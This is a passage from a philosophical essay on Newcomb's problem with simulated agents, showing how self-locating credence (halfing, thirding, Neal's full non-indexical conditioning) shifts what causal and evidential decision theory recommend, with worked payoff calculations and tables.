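The first term is the effect of the agent's choice, and the second is the evidence that choice gives about what the other agent, simulated or real, chooses. CDT counts only the effect, so its answer doesn't depend on R. At R = 0.5 the choice gives no evidence about the other agent's, and CDT and evidential decision theory agree exactly. An evidential reasoner would take both boxes at that accuracy in the standard problem, but here it takes one because it may be the simulation, whose choice puts the million in the box.

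We get the same total if we assess the choice as a policy. Aaronson considers someone who tries to get round the problem by tossing a coin, taking one box with probability p, while the predictor fills the box with that same probability. The same thing happens if the real agent and a single simulation each toss their own coin. The expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is highest when p = 1. The policy governs both the agent and the simulation, so changing it from always taking both boxes to always taking one is worth $999,000. But the agent and the simulation can still choose differently. Neal shows that when the predictor goes by the majority of several simulations, copies that randomise very slightly do a few cents better than copies that always take one box, which couldn't happen if the copies were a single person making a single choice.

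### When accuracy does matter to the causal reasoner

Neal says that CDT recommends taking one box in this scenario whatever the value of R. That is true of his table, where the predictor always acts on the simulated choice and errs only when the real agent chooses differently from the simulation.

He mentions another way for mistakes to arise. The simulation might be excellent, but a careless assistant might sometimes fill the boxes wrongly afterwards. Suppose the assistant makes a mistake 30% of the time, so that R is about 0.7. A simulated agent that takes one box now raises the chance of a million from 0.3 to 0.7. Its choice is worth $400,000 to the real agent, not $1,000,000. With s at a half, the causal advantage of one-boxing falls to

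0.5 × $400,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $199,500,

and the threshold for s rises from 1/1001 to 1/401. If the assistant filled the box at random, the simulated choice would have no effect on it, and CDT would go back to recommending both boxes.

A causal reasoner can ignore the predictor's record only if it knows what causes the predictor's errors. If the simulation often chooses differently from the real agent, its choice still completely determines what goes in the box. That choice has less influence if the errors come from a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box incorrectly. The record of right and wrong predictions could look the same in both cases.

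### Is this still causal decision theory?

One reader of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a theory on which a choice can affect an earlier prediction isn't causal decision theory. The student replied that neither the simulated choice nor the real one affects anything in its own past. The simulated choice comes first and influences the prediction, while the real choice comes later and influences only which boxes the real agent takes.

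The agent believes that it may be real, in which case its choice doesn't affect the box, and that it may be the simulation, in which case it chooses before the box is filled. The objection would be a good one if the agent instead believed that it was real and that its choice would still fill the box. Another commenter suggested treating the real and simulated agents as different people who make separate decisions but will probably choose the same way. The commenter added that people are often unsure about their place in the world. Someone might know from family stories that they are descended from a famous person without knowing whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild, and CDT works well despite that uncertainty.

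A closer everyday parallel is an email warning a friend who plans to rent a damp flat. The sender doesn't know whether the friend has already signed the lease. The warning is useless if they have, but otherwise it may save them a year's rent. The sender can decide whether to write using ordinary causal reasoning. In Newcomb's problem the agent is unsure about its own position in time rather than someone else's, which is stranger, but the calculation has the same form.

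The same beliefs also change what CDT recommends in other problems. The forum post applies them to counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, provided it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. A causal reasoner that knows it is real and that the coin has landed tails will refuse, because paying gets it nothing.

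Suppose the predictor simulates the request only when the coin lands heads. Anyone who hears the request is then either the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. If the agent gives these equal credence, the causal advantage of paying is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950. The agent pays for the same reason that it takes one box, though without the simulation it would have regarded the $100 as a loss with no benefit.

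### Does the simulated agent want the real one to be paid?

The simulated agent never gets any money. When Aaronson reused his argument in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked what the simulated person would find on opening the box. Another replied that the predictor already has what it needs by then and could stop the simulation. Neal likewise expects the simulated agent to stop existing soon after it decides.

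So why should it care what the real agent receives? In a reply to a reader of his original post, Aaronson said that the simulated person's goal was still "by assumption" to maximise the earnings of the person in the real world. The argument does need that assumption. Suppose the agent is purely selfish, and values a payment only if it will be around to receive it. The gains of $1,000,000 in the last two rows of the table then become zero, and the causal advantage of one box is

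s × $0 − (1 − s) × $1,000.

This is negative for every value of s below 1. Even if such an agent were 99% sure that it was the simulation, it would take both boxes, because its choice affects its own wealth only in the remaining 1% of cases. It might have a selfish reason to keep deliberating for as long as possible, but that doesn't favour either choice. Neal accepts this result. He says that an agent with no concern for the real participant should assume it is real when deciding, in which case EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends both, for the usual reasons.

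In his 2006 paper, Neal offered two ways to avoid this. The simulated person might have sympathy for the real one, or might have intended all along to give the money to a worthy charity. The second is more secure, because somebody who wants a hospital to have a million dollars doesn't care which chooser gets it there. A simulation that has inherited this wish has every reason to take one box, so that the predictor puts the money in it. The same goes for a parent who wants to pay for a child's education, since the simulated parent remembers the child too. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of personal identity. But it does change the chooser's motive. The usual story is about a person who wants to be rich, and a two-boxer can fairly ask what that person should do.

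In that person's case, Neal relies on the simulated agent's sympathy for the real one. He thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care about the real agent, since their thoughts are almost identical and the simulation is never sure that it isn't the real agent. In a footnote, he doubts that such indifference is even coherent. It would require a special concern for "me" that didn't extend to people who closely resemble me. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so I would also have no concern for my own future self. Since every decision has its effects in the future, an egoist of this kind would have no selfish reason to prefer one choice to another.

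The argument works against somebody who cares only about the person they are at this instant. Ordinary selfish people also care about the later person who will remember today and live with its consequences, and the real agent isn't related to the simulation in that way. Both continue the life of the person who walked into the building, but the real agent will never remember what the simulation thought while it was choosing. An egoist could consistently care only about those who continue its own present thoughts. This outlook may be unattractive, but Neal hasn't shown that it is incoherent.

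Being unsure whether it is real or simulated doesn't make an agent care what its real counterpart receives. The agent can want the money if it is real and not care about it if it is simulated. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether a lottery ticket is theirs or a neighbour's may hope it wins if it is theirs, but not care if it is the neighbour's.

This part of the case is also in some tension with the reply about backward causation. If the real agent and the simulation are two people, each making their own decision, it is easy to see that the causation is ordinary. But then we need to explain why the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. One of Neal's own conditions for a valid Newcomb problem is that participants aren't trying to affect what other participants receive. If the two are one person, this concern needs no explanation, but it is harder to say that each choice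 has only its own ordinary effects. Aaronson keeps both advantages by stipulating that the two are separate entities tethered together.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* is more cautious. The student isn't sure that an agent which knew it was a simulation would try to benefit its real counterpart, and admits that this "may be a failure point of the theory". The post adds that anybody designing an agent to maximise utility would probably want to build in concern for the real counterpart. That is probably true, since the designer wants the real agent to be paid. But the designer's reason for building in this concern doesn't give a simulation that lacks it any reason to acquire it.

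The premise is less demanding than it may look, though, because the simulated agent doesn't have to care about the real agent's money as much as it would care about its own. Let w be the weight it gives to a dollar that goes to the real agent, where 1 means that it counts the dollar as if it were its own and 0 means complete indifference. CDT recommends one box when

s × w × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000.

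With s at a half, this becomes w > 0.001.

| Weight given to the real agent's money | Causal advantage of one box, with s = ½ |
|---|---|
| 100% | $499,500 |
| 10% | $49,500 |
| 1% | $4,500 |
| 0.1% | $0 |
| 0% | −$500 |

If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, the break-even point is 0.1% of full weight. It will take one box if, as a simulation, it would give up a dollar of its own to get the real agent slightly more than $1,000. Plenty of people would do that for a stranger, so the agent doesn't need any special kinship with its original. It needs more concern if it has a lower credence in being simulated, and at s = 0.01 the weight has to be almost 10%. In either case, it has to care more about the real agent than about the predictor, who would otherwise keep the million, because a perfectly impartial simulation would see no gain in moving the money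 from one to the other.

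## How likely should the agent think it is that it is the simulation?

With one real agent and one simulation, a credence of 1/2 seems the obvious answer. Nothing either of them notices is likelier for one than for the other. Neal writes this as a condition on everything the agent knows, B. If W is the event that the agent is real, then

Pr(W | B) = Pr(not W | B) = 1/2.

This assumes that the agent knows how many simulations there are. If the predictor ran three, the same reasoning would give a credence of 3/4 in being simulated. The reasoning also assumes that each chooser should count equally, however long it runs. Neal's predictor runs the simulation faster than real life so that it can fill the boxes in time. If a single simulation ran at a hundred times normal speed, an agent that divided its credence by clock time would put its chance of being the simulation at 1/101. But the simulated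 agent has as many thoughts as the real one and can't see a clock outside its room, so it is hard to see why speed should matter.

A credence of 1/2 in being the simulation also assumes that the agent and the simulation count as two choosers. Neal raises a doubt about this for artificial intelligences that can be copied exactly. He asks whether two identical runs of a program produce two conscious beings or only one. If they produce two, a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors might also count as two simulations, which would raise the agent's credence in being simulated from 1/2 to 2/3. If they produce one, it is unclear whether a barely perceptible difference in some of the colours would be enough to make two. Neal wonders whether the answer matters for anything, but it can matter a good deal to a causal reasoner.

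If the agent is certain that there are two choosers, one real and one simulated, it can assign probability 1/2 to being the simulation without a theory of self-locating belief. But the probability is disputed when the agent doesn't know whether the predictor has run a simulation.

### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example of this kind of uncertainty is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and later put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they leave her asleep until Wednesday, when the experiment ends. If it landed tails, they use a drug to make her forget Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

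David Lewis answered 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking up. This view is called halfing. Each possible world keeps its prior probability, and Beauty divides the tails half equally between Monday and Tuesday. Elga answered 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads. This view is called thirding, and it gives a world more weight if it contains more wakings.

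In his 2006 paper, Neal calls the case for a 1/3 probability of heads conclusive. In one of his arguments, somebody tells Beauty it is Monday. If her probability for heads was 1/2, by Bayes's theorem it should now be 2/3, because Monday was certain given heads and only 50% likely given tails. Neal finds this ridiculous, since she is now like anybody else who has had a good night's sleep and has to guess how a fair coin lands. Elga got to 1/3 by starting from the premise that heads and tails should be equally likely once she knows it is Monday. Monday and Tuesday are also equally likely given tails, so her three possible situations each have a probability of 1/3.

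Some halfers, including Nick Bostrom, think Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she hears that it is Monday. This position, called double halving, avoids raising her credence to 2/3, but its defenders have to explain why she can rule out one of her three possible situations without changing her mind about the coin.

Neal's second argument uses a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, somebody offers her a bet in which she wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents and should refuse. If it is 1/3, she expects to gain about 33 cents and should accept. On Sunday she can work out that she should expect to profit by accepting every time, because she will win the bet twice if the coin lands tails.

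Neal also has a version without drugs. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of them or both. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you don't know which city comes first. Your birth was certain if the coin landed tails and had a chance of 1/2 if it landed heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If you learn from the guidebook that your city comes first, the probability goes back to 1/2.

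### A predictor that doesn't always simulate

Cooper and colleagues show that Newcomb's problem can have the same structure. They suggest how a predictor could be right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. If it lands heads, the predictor runs no simulation and fills the box with probability ½. If the simulation chooses as the real agent does, a one-boxer finds the million with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, and a two-boxer finds it with probability 0.25.

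The real agent plays the part of the waking that always happens, and the simulation is the extra one. (The simulation comes first here, but that makes no difference to the counting.)

| The agent is | Halfing | Thirding | Gain from taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Real, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | +$1,000,000 |

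The causal advantage of one-boxing is then

- with halfing, ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250
- with thirding, ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

CDT recommends one box either way, since both credences are far above 1/1001. But only the thirding figure has a simple relation to the value of the policy. From the ex ante standpoint, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000. There is one chooser after heads and there are two after tails, so the expected number is 1.5, and

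1.5 × $332,667 ≈ $499,000.

This is because thirding sets the credence in each position equal to the expected number of choosers in that position, divided by the expected number of choosers overall. Multiplying by 1.5, the expected number overall, undoes the division. The $1,000,000 that a simulated chooser gains by taking one box is then weighted by 0.5, and the $1,000 that a real chooser loses is weighted by 1. Multiplying the halfing figure by 1.5 gives $373,875, which is too low.

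### Prizes that make the rules disagree

With the usual prizes, the choice between halfing and thirding changes a number but not the decision. Here is an example, which isn't in Cooper and colleagues' paper, where it changes the decision. Keep the coin, but let the opaque box hold $1,000 or nothing and the transparent box $400. If s is the agent's credence that it is the simulation, CDT recommends one box when

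s × $1,000 > (1 − s) × $400,

or s > 2/7. This is about 0.286, between the halfer's 1/4 and the thirder's 1/3. The halfer expects to lose $50 by taking one box and so takes both. The thirder expects to gain about $67 and takes one. As a policy, one-boxing is worth $750 and two-boxing $650, so a causal reasoner who is a halfer does $100 worse on average. The same thing happens whenever the small prize is between a third and a half of the big one.

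A halfer might reply that beliefs about where one is aren't supposed to maximise winnings. But the halfer's choice also depends on details of the predictor that don't affect anybody's prospects. Suppose that the predictor always runs one simulation, and a careless assistant then fills the box wrongly 25% of the time. The predictor is still right 75% of the time, and both policies are worth exactly what they were before. Now there are certainly two choosers, so halfers and thirders agree that s is 1/2. A simulated choice to take one box raises the chance of a full box from 0.25 to 0.75, which is worth $500, and the causal advantage of one-boxing is

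½ × $500 − ½ × $400 = $50.

So the causal halfer takes one box if the errors come from the assistant, and both boxes if they come from the coin. The causal thirder takes one box in both cases. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with thirding, CDT allows the same policies whichever simulation model we use to represent a given dependence on the agent's policy.

### Why thirding goes with CDT and halfing with EDT

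An evidential halfer takes one box in the $400 example. It reasons that if it takes one box, any simulation of it probably does too. If the two always choose alike, one-boxing is worth $500 on average after heads and $1,000 after tails, while two-boxing is worth $900 and $400. With heads and tails at 1/2 each, one-boxing is worth $750 on average and two-boxing $650, the same as from the ex ante standpoint.

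Causal and evidential agents need different credences because only the evidential agent accounts for the second chooser when it evaluates a choice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) discusses the causal side with the story of an absentminded driver on a highway, who must take the second exit to get home but can't tell the exits apart. A causal reasoner at one exit holds fixed what he does at the other, because turning off now doesn't cause him to do anything different there. A causal agent in Newcomb's problem likewise counts the effect of one choice at a time. Two such choices are made after tails, so the agent has to give that world extra weight, which it does by thirding. An evidential agent already considers both choices when it asks what would happen after tails, so if it also adopts thirding, it counts the second chooser twice.

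*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) illustrates the double counting with a Sleeping Beauty game. Choosing Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each waking if it landed tails. Before the experiment, the expected payoff is 2.5 for always choosing Left and 2 for always choosing Right. A causal thirder compares ⅓ × 5 with ⅔ × 2 and correctly picks Left. An evidential thirder compares ⅓ × 5 with ⅔ × 2 × 2 and picks Right, because she counts the second waking twice, in the credence of ⅔ and in the doubled payoff.

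The same mistake appears in the coin-tossing Newcomb problem if we raise the small prize to $600, which makes two-boxing the better policy. A positive figure in this table means that the agent takes one box.

| How the agent reasons | Advantage of one box, small prize $400 | Advantage of one box, small prize $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante policy | +$100 | −$100 |
| CDT with thirding | +$67 | −$67 |
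| CDT with halfing | −$50 | −$200 |
| EDT with halfing | +$100 | −$100 |
| EDT with thirding | +$267 | +$67 |

Cooper and colleagues trace the first successful pairing to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who proved in 1997 that a causal thirder can always endorse the ex ante optimal policy if all the other choosers are exact copies. The idea that halfers should use EDT comes from a 2010 paper by the philosopher Briggs. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives general versions of both pairings, using double halving for EDT. The pairings agree in any game where the player never faces the same situation twice without being able to tell.

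Halfing with EDT doesn't always lead to the right choice, though. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* includes a game with two distinguishable decision situations, and an evidential halfer chooses wrongly in both.

These results support combinations of a credence and a decision theory much more than they support either part alone. For example, Neal says that Beauty would refuse his bet at a credence of 1/2, which is true only if she reasons causally. An evidential halfer expects to accept at every waking, so she calculates ½ × $4 − ½ × $3 = $0.50 and accepts too. The bet therefore gives a halfer as much reason to abandon CDT as to abandon halfing.

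A causal reasoner who wants to follow the best policy has a motive to be a thirder, but that motive isn't evidence that the reasoner is the simulation. If thirding is correct, there should be an argument for it that doesn't depend on the winnings.

### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal offers such an argument, called full non-indexical conditioning. The agent should condition on the fact that the world contains *someone* with exactly its memories and experiences, down to the most trivial detail, but not on the further "indexical" fact that it is that person.

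Lewis said that Beauty learns nothing when she wakes up. Neal replies that she learns a great deal, although none of it seems relevant. Perhaps a fly is crawling up the wall, whereas on another day it would crawl down, and her heart rate won't be quite the same on two days either. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given waking includes exactly the experiences she is having. After heads, there is one chance for these experiences to occur, and after tails there are two. So

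Pr(heads | someone has these experiences) ≈ ½ε / (½ε + ½ × 2ε) = 1/3.

Neal tests this by adding a prince who sleeps in the same room and wakes on both days, however the coin lands. When the prince finds Beauty awake, he should clearly assign 1/3 to heads, since he had only a 1/2 chance of finding her awake if the coin landed heads and was certain to if it landed tails. Beauty has the same information and can follow his reasoning, so Neal sees no reason for her to disagree.

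The prince also creates a problem for halfers who reason as if they were picked at random from some group of observers, because their answer depends on the group. If it includes only Beauty's wakings, she gets 1/2. If it also includes the prince's, she gets 2/5, and if it includes everyone who wakes up anywhere, she gets almost exactly 1/3. A halfer in Newcomb's problem would also have to decide whom to count besides the agent and its simulation.

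Thirding also has an awkward consequence. Bostrom imagines a presumptuous philosopher who is nearly certain that the universe contains trillions of intelligent species rather than ten, just because there would then be more observers he could be. Similarly, a participant in Newcomb's problem might think there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor runs a billion simulations, and that otherwise it runs none. Thirding would make this participant 99.9% sure of being simulated. Neal's method usually gives the same answers as thirding, and he accepts the philosopher's conclusion when the rival theories differ only in how densely observers fill a universe of fixed size. When the theories differ in the size of the universe, he thinks the thought experiment is too extreme for us to learn anything from it.

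Neal's method can be applied to the coin-tossing predictor, although Neal doesn't do so. If the simulation is good but imperfect, the real and simulated agents will differ in many tiny details. Tails then gives two chances for the agent's exact experiences to occur, so the probability of tails rises to 2/3. Dividing that equally between the real agent and the simulation gives s = 1/3, as thirding does.

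A perfect simulation changes the answer. If the simulated agent has exactly the experiences of the real one, a second run doesn't give them a second chance to occur, and their probability is ε however the coin lands. The agent learns nothing about the coin and s is 1/4, the halfer's figure. In between, let d be the probability that the simulation matches the real agent's experiences in every detail, given what those experiences are. Then

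s = (2 − d) / (2 × (3 − d)),

which falls from 1/3 to 1/4 as d goes from 0 to 1. In the $400 example, a causal reasoner who follows Neal's method will take one box only if d is below 2/3. A more faithful simulation would make it switch to both boxes, although one-boxing remains the better policy.

Neal could reasonably object that this never happens to people. He thinks that exactly repeated experiences may be impossible in principle, and that assuming them has confused the debate about Beauty. But the case is easy to arrange for a program in an artificial environment. There, the answer depends on whether two identical runs are one conscious being or two, a question Neal raises. If they are two, and each controls only its own run, the causal reasoner takes both boxes and does worse on average. If they are one, a single choice after tails determines both whether the box is filled and what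 the real agent takes, so one-boxing gains $1,000 and loses $400. After heads, one-boxing only loses $400. If the probability of tails is ½, the causal advantage of one-boxing is ½ × $600 − ½ × $400 = $100, which equals the value of the policy.

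## What if the agent can tell whether it is the simulation?

In the cases so far, CDT recommends one box because the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. Now suppose the agent can tell. For example, it might know that the predictor's computer can't simulate smells, so it can find out which it is by sniffing the carpet.

A causal reasoner that cares about the real agent's money now takes one box if it smells nothing, because it is then the simulation and its choice leads the predictor to put the million in the real box. If it smells carpet, it is real, and it takes both boxes. The real agent leaves with $1,001,000, the most anyone can get. But the predictor expected the real agent to take one box, and it will make the same mistake with every agent of this kind. Perfect recognition, used this way, is therefore incompatible with an accurate predictor.

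Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, remarks that if we knew whether we were in the real world or in the simulation, the simulation would no longer serve its purpose. This is true of agents that act on that knowledge. An agent that can tell which it is in, but takes one box in both cases, is as easy to predict as an agent that can't tell.

### Imperfect recognition

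In the following example, which doesn't come from the literature, recognition is a matter of degree. A software defect makes the lights in the simulated room flicker with probability a, and old wiring makes the lights in the real room flicker with probability b. Whether the lights flicker in one room is independent of whether they flicker in the other, and the agent knows both probabilities. Its policy is to take one box if the lights flicker and both if they don't.

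The predictor fills the box if the simulated lights flicker, and the real agent picks up the extra $1,000 if the real lights stay steady. So the expected payoff is

1,000,000a + 1,000(1 − b).

The forecast is right if the lights flicker in both rooms or in neither:

Accuracy = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Always taking one box pays $1,000,000. The flicker policy beats it when 1,000,000a + 1,000(1 − b) > 1,000,000, which rearranges to

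1 − b > 1,000(1 − a).

The real lights have to be more than a thousand times as likely to stay steady as the simulated ones.

CDT reaches the same condition without considering policies. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on being the simulation and then sees steady lights. By Bayes's theorem, its credence that it is the simulation becomes

s = (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)].

CDT recommends taking both boxes when s × $1,000,000 < (1 − s) × $1,000. Putting in this value of s gives 1,000(1 − a) < 1 − b, the same condition as before.

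| Simulated lights flicker (a) | Real lights flicker (b) | Payoff of the flicker policy | Accuracy | What CDT takes when the lights are steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1,001,000 | 0 | Both boxes |
| 0.9995 | 0.4 | $1,000,100 | 0.40 | Both boxes |
| 0.9995 | 0.6 | $999,900 | 0.60 | One box |
| 0.99 | 0 | $991,000 | 0.01 | One box |
| 0.999999 | 0.99 | $1,000,009 | 0.99 | Both boxes |

In the second row, the agent can tell quite well whether it is the simulation, but it makes only $100 more than it would by always taking one box. The predictor's accuracy falls to about 0.40, worse than a coin toss. In the fourth row, steady lights make the agent 99% sure that it is real, and it should still take one box. If it took both whenever the lights were steady, the simulation would also take both in the one run in a hundred when its lights fail to flicker. The real agent would then lose $10,000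 on average, ten times what it can gain by taking both.

The predictor's accuracy therefore limits how often the real agent can recognise itself and act on it. The flicker policy can't beat one-boxing unless a is above 0.999. The predictor then almost always forecasts one box, so it is almost always wrong when the real agent takes both. If the predictor is right about this agent with probability R, where R is above a half, the real agent can take both boxes at most 1 − R of the time. Against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the agent can gain at most $10, and it gains nothing unless the simulated lights fail to flicker in fewer than one in 100,000 runs. At 99.99% accuracy, it can gain at most ten cents.

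These limits apply to the predictor's accuracy on this particular agent. A predictor that is 99% accurate overall could be wrong every time about the one participant in a hundred who can smell the carpet. But a participant who knows they have this ability knows that the 99% figure doesn't apply to them, so they violate the independence condition, as an agent does when it learns its scan result.

Neal argues in the other direction, that a simulation the agent can't tell from reality should also predict accurately. He finds it hard to imagine one that is right only 70% of the time. His own examples suggest that such a simulation isn't so hard to imagine. He says a person's choice might depend on whether they happen to remember something, or whether their pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. A simulation in which the lead breaks doesn't feel any less real than one in which it holds.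 An agent can't notice that its experiences differ from its counterpart's, because it has only its own. To tell whether it is in a simulation, it needs to know in advance how simulations differ from reality, as the agent in the flickering room does.

### What does the predictor show the simulation?

If both boxes are transparent, their contents can give the agent the same kind of clue. The usual advice to take both boxes on seeing the million assumes that the agent is real. A simulated agent may also see a million before the predictor has filled the real box.

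Since the simulation comes first, the predictor has to decide what to show it. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, the predictor is an infallible simulator that predicts whether the agent will take one box if it sees the million. It can do this by running one simulation in which the agent sees a full box.

An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million will never find a full box in reality, so it seems contradictory to ask what it would do with one. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* discusses the same difficulty in the case of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who predicts perfectly gives lifts only to people who will pay once they reach town. Somebody who never pays will never get there, so it seems contradictory to ask what they would do in town.

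One solution is to suppose that the driver mistakenly picks up a non-payer one time in 10,000. But people may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one. The post's own solution is to distinguish a situation from an input that represents it. A program that never pays can still receive the input "you are in town" and respond, even if no driver would ever take it there. Similarly, the predictor can give a simulated two-boxer an input showing a million dollars and see what it does.

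With this rule, an agent that sees an empty box knows that it is real, because the only simulation saw a full one. If it sees a full box, it can't be sure. Let q be its probability that the real box is full. The simulation certainly sees a million and the real agent sees one with probability q, so if the agent weights these two positions accordingly,

s = 1 / (1 + q).

The value of s is never below 1/2. An agent certain it will take one box has q = 1 and s = 1/2. An agent certain it will take both has q = 0 and s = 1. Oddly, this second agent sees a million dollars and concludes that it must be the simulation, because its real counterpart will find an empty box. Under CDT, both agents should leave the $1,000 behind, as long as they care about the real agent's money.

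### Two simulations, or one and a half

In *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Dawn Drescher compares several schemes of this sort. (Gary Drescher, who described "agent simulates predictor", is a different person.) An agent that can see into both boxes has four possible policies. A one-boxer always takes one box and a two-boxer always takes both. A conformist takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, while a rebel does the opposite.

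In the "2 Sim." scheme, the predictor runs two simulations and shows a full box to one and an empty box to the other. In "1.5 Sim.", it runs one of these first, and runs the other only if the agent's choice doesn't fit what it saw, such as taking both boxes when there was a million. This is how each policy determines the contents of the real box:

| Policy | One simulation, sees a full box | 2 Sim. | 1.5 Sim., full box first | 1.5 Sim., empty box first |
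|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Two-boxer | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Conformist | Full | Default | Full | Empty |
| Rebel | Empty | Default | Default | Default |

The default is whatever the predictor has decided to do with agents whose choices depend on the display. Whatever the contents, the predictor will be wrong about a rebel and right about a conformist. Neal points out that in both cases the forecast affects the choice, unlike in the standard problem, and he thinks such scenarios aren't entirely coherent.

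Drescher thinks an empty box is the more natural default, but also suggests discouraging rebels with a third display, in which both boxes are empty. A rebel who saw this would know that it was real, because the predictor never shows that display to a simulation, but there would be no money left to take.

For 2 Sim., Drescher puts the probability of being in a simulation at 2/3. There are always two simulated choosers and one real one, so halfing and thirding agree. This figure is clearly right before the agent looks in the boxes, but less obviously right afterwards, because only one of the two simulations sees a million. The formula s = 1/(1 + q) applies again, and it gives 2/3 only if the agent thinks the real box is equally likely to be full or empty. That fits the agents Drescher has in mind, which have no strong inclination either way, or none they know of.

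In 1.5 Sim., the number of simulations varies, so the two rules disagree. Suppose the predictor is equally likely to start with either display, and the agent is equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer. Events can then go in four equally likely ways.

| First display | Agent's policy | Choosers | Who sees a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box | One-boxer | One simulated, one real | The simulation and the real agent |
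| Full box | Two-boxer | Two simulated, one real | The first simulation |
| Empty box | One-boxer | Two simulated, one real | The second simulation and the real agent |
| Empty box | Two-boxer | One simulated, one real | Nobody |

An agent that sees a million could be in any of five positions, three of which are simulated. Thirding gives each position the same weight, so s = 3/5. The first form of halfing that Drescher uses divides the probability of each row equally among its choosers. Each position in the first row then gets more weight, because that row has only two choosers, so s = 7/12. With the usual prizes, the difference between 0.6 and 0.583 doesn't affect the decision.

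Drescher also worries about agents that know their own inclinations. An agent strongly inclined to take one box would be surprised to see an empty one, and would think it more likely that it was simulated. If it saw a full box, it would think it more likely that it was real. That belief might make taking both boxes more attractive and so undermine the inclination that produced it. For 2 Sim., the formula shows that this effect is limited. However confident the agent is that it will take one box, seeing a million leaves it at least 50% sure that it is simulated, far above the 1/1001 that CDT needs in the standard simulation case.

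Drescher concludes that self-locating uncertainty leads both EDT and CDT to take one box. For CDT, this depends on the default. Suppose the predictor uses 2 Sim. and leaves the box empty for conformists and rebels, so that it fills the real box only if *both* simulations take one box. A causal reasoner that sees an empty box has to consider what the other simulation will do when it sees a full one. If it is sure that the other will take both boxes, nothing it does can fill the real box, so it should take both in case it is real. A causal reasoner that expects to take both boxes whatever it sees therefore has no reason to change its mind.

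The agent is at least 50% sure that it is a simulation, so it should switch to taking one box if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other simulation will take one box. Drescher is unsure whether EDT and CDT agents can realise that all their copies will decide alike in identical situations. Even if they can, that doesn't solve this problem, because the two simulations see different things. The problem doesn't arise in the version with a single simulation and a full box.

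### "You or a simulation of you"

The transparent Newcomb's problem normally states that "you see a full box", but the simulation argument replaces this with "you or a simulation of you sees a full box". *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* accepts the new reading but objects to people adopting it without saying so.

Taken literally, the original statement leaves you nothing to decide if the predictor is perfect. The predictor fills the box only for people who will take one box on seeing the million, and you see the million, so you will take one box. To get a real decision problem, we have to relax some assumption, usually that you are really there. The post regards this choice as a social convention about what counts as the same problem, which mathematics can't settle.

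One reader replied that a predictor could easily simulate a two-boxer and show it a simulated full box, and wrote a short computer program to prove that the story was consistent. The blogger didn't dispute the program, but said that treating it as a model of Newcomb's problem still needed justification. This seems right, because the program shows that the predictor's procedure makes sense but not that "you" in the problem refers to whoever is looking at a full box, simulated or not.

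The literal reading is trivial only for a perfect predictor, though. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a two-boxer can really find a full box, and we can ask what the agent should do without mentioning simulations. Anyone who insists that "you" means the real person then stipulates that s = 0, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. A defender of the simulation argument can't overrule this stipulation, but can ask how the agent is supposed to know that it is the real person.

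The blogger goes further and thinks people who say the agent might be in the simulation are confused. The predictor may need to copy only the parts of a mind that make decisions, and these may not be enough to make a person. A commenter responded that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation. One could replace somebody's neurons with tiny machines one at a time, gradually move the result into software, and then simplify the software step by step. The commenter concluded that decision theory can't have separate rules for people and simulations of them.

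The blogger compared this to selling a Michael Jackson CD with a forged autograph that matches a real one atom for atom. The seller has still lied, and anybody with a complete description of the universe could tell who signed the CD. But the agent doesn't have such a description. Whether it is real or simulated may be a definite fact, like the origin of the signature, that it can't discover by examining itself. The suggestion about copying only part of a mind threatens the argument more, because it leaves open whether the simulation has any experiences.

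### If the simulation isn't conscious

A person who rejects functionalism may be certain that they are real, because they think any simulation of them would be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. For them s is zero, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

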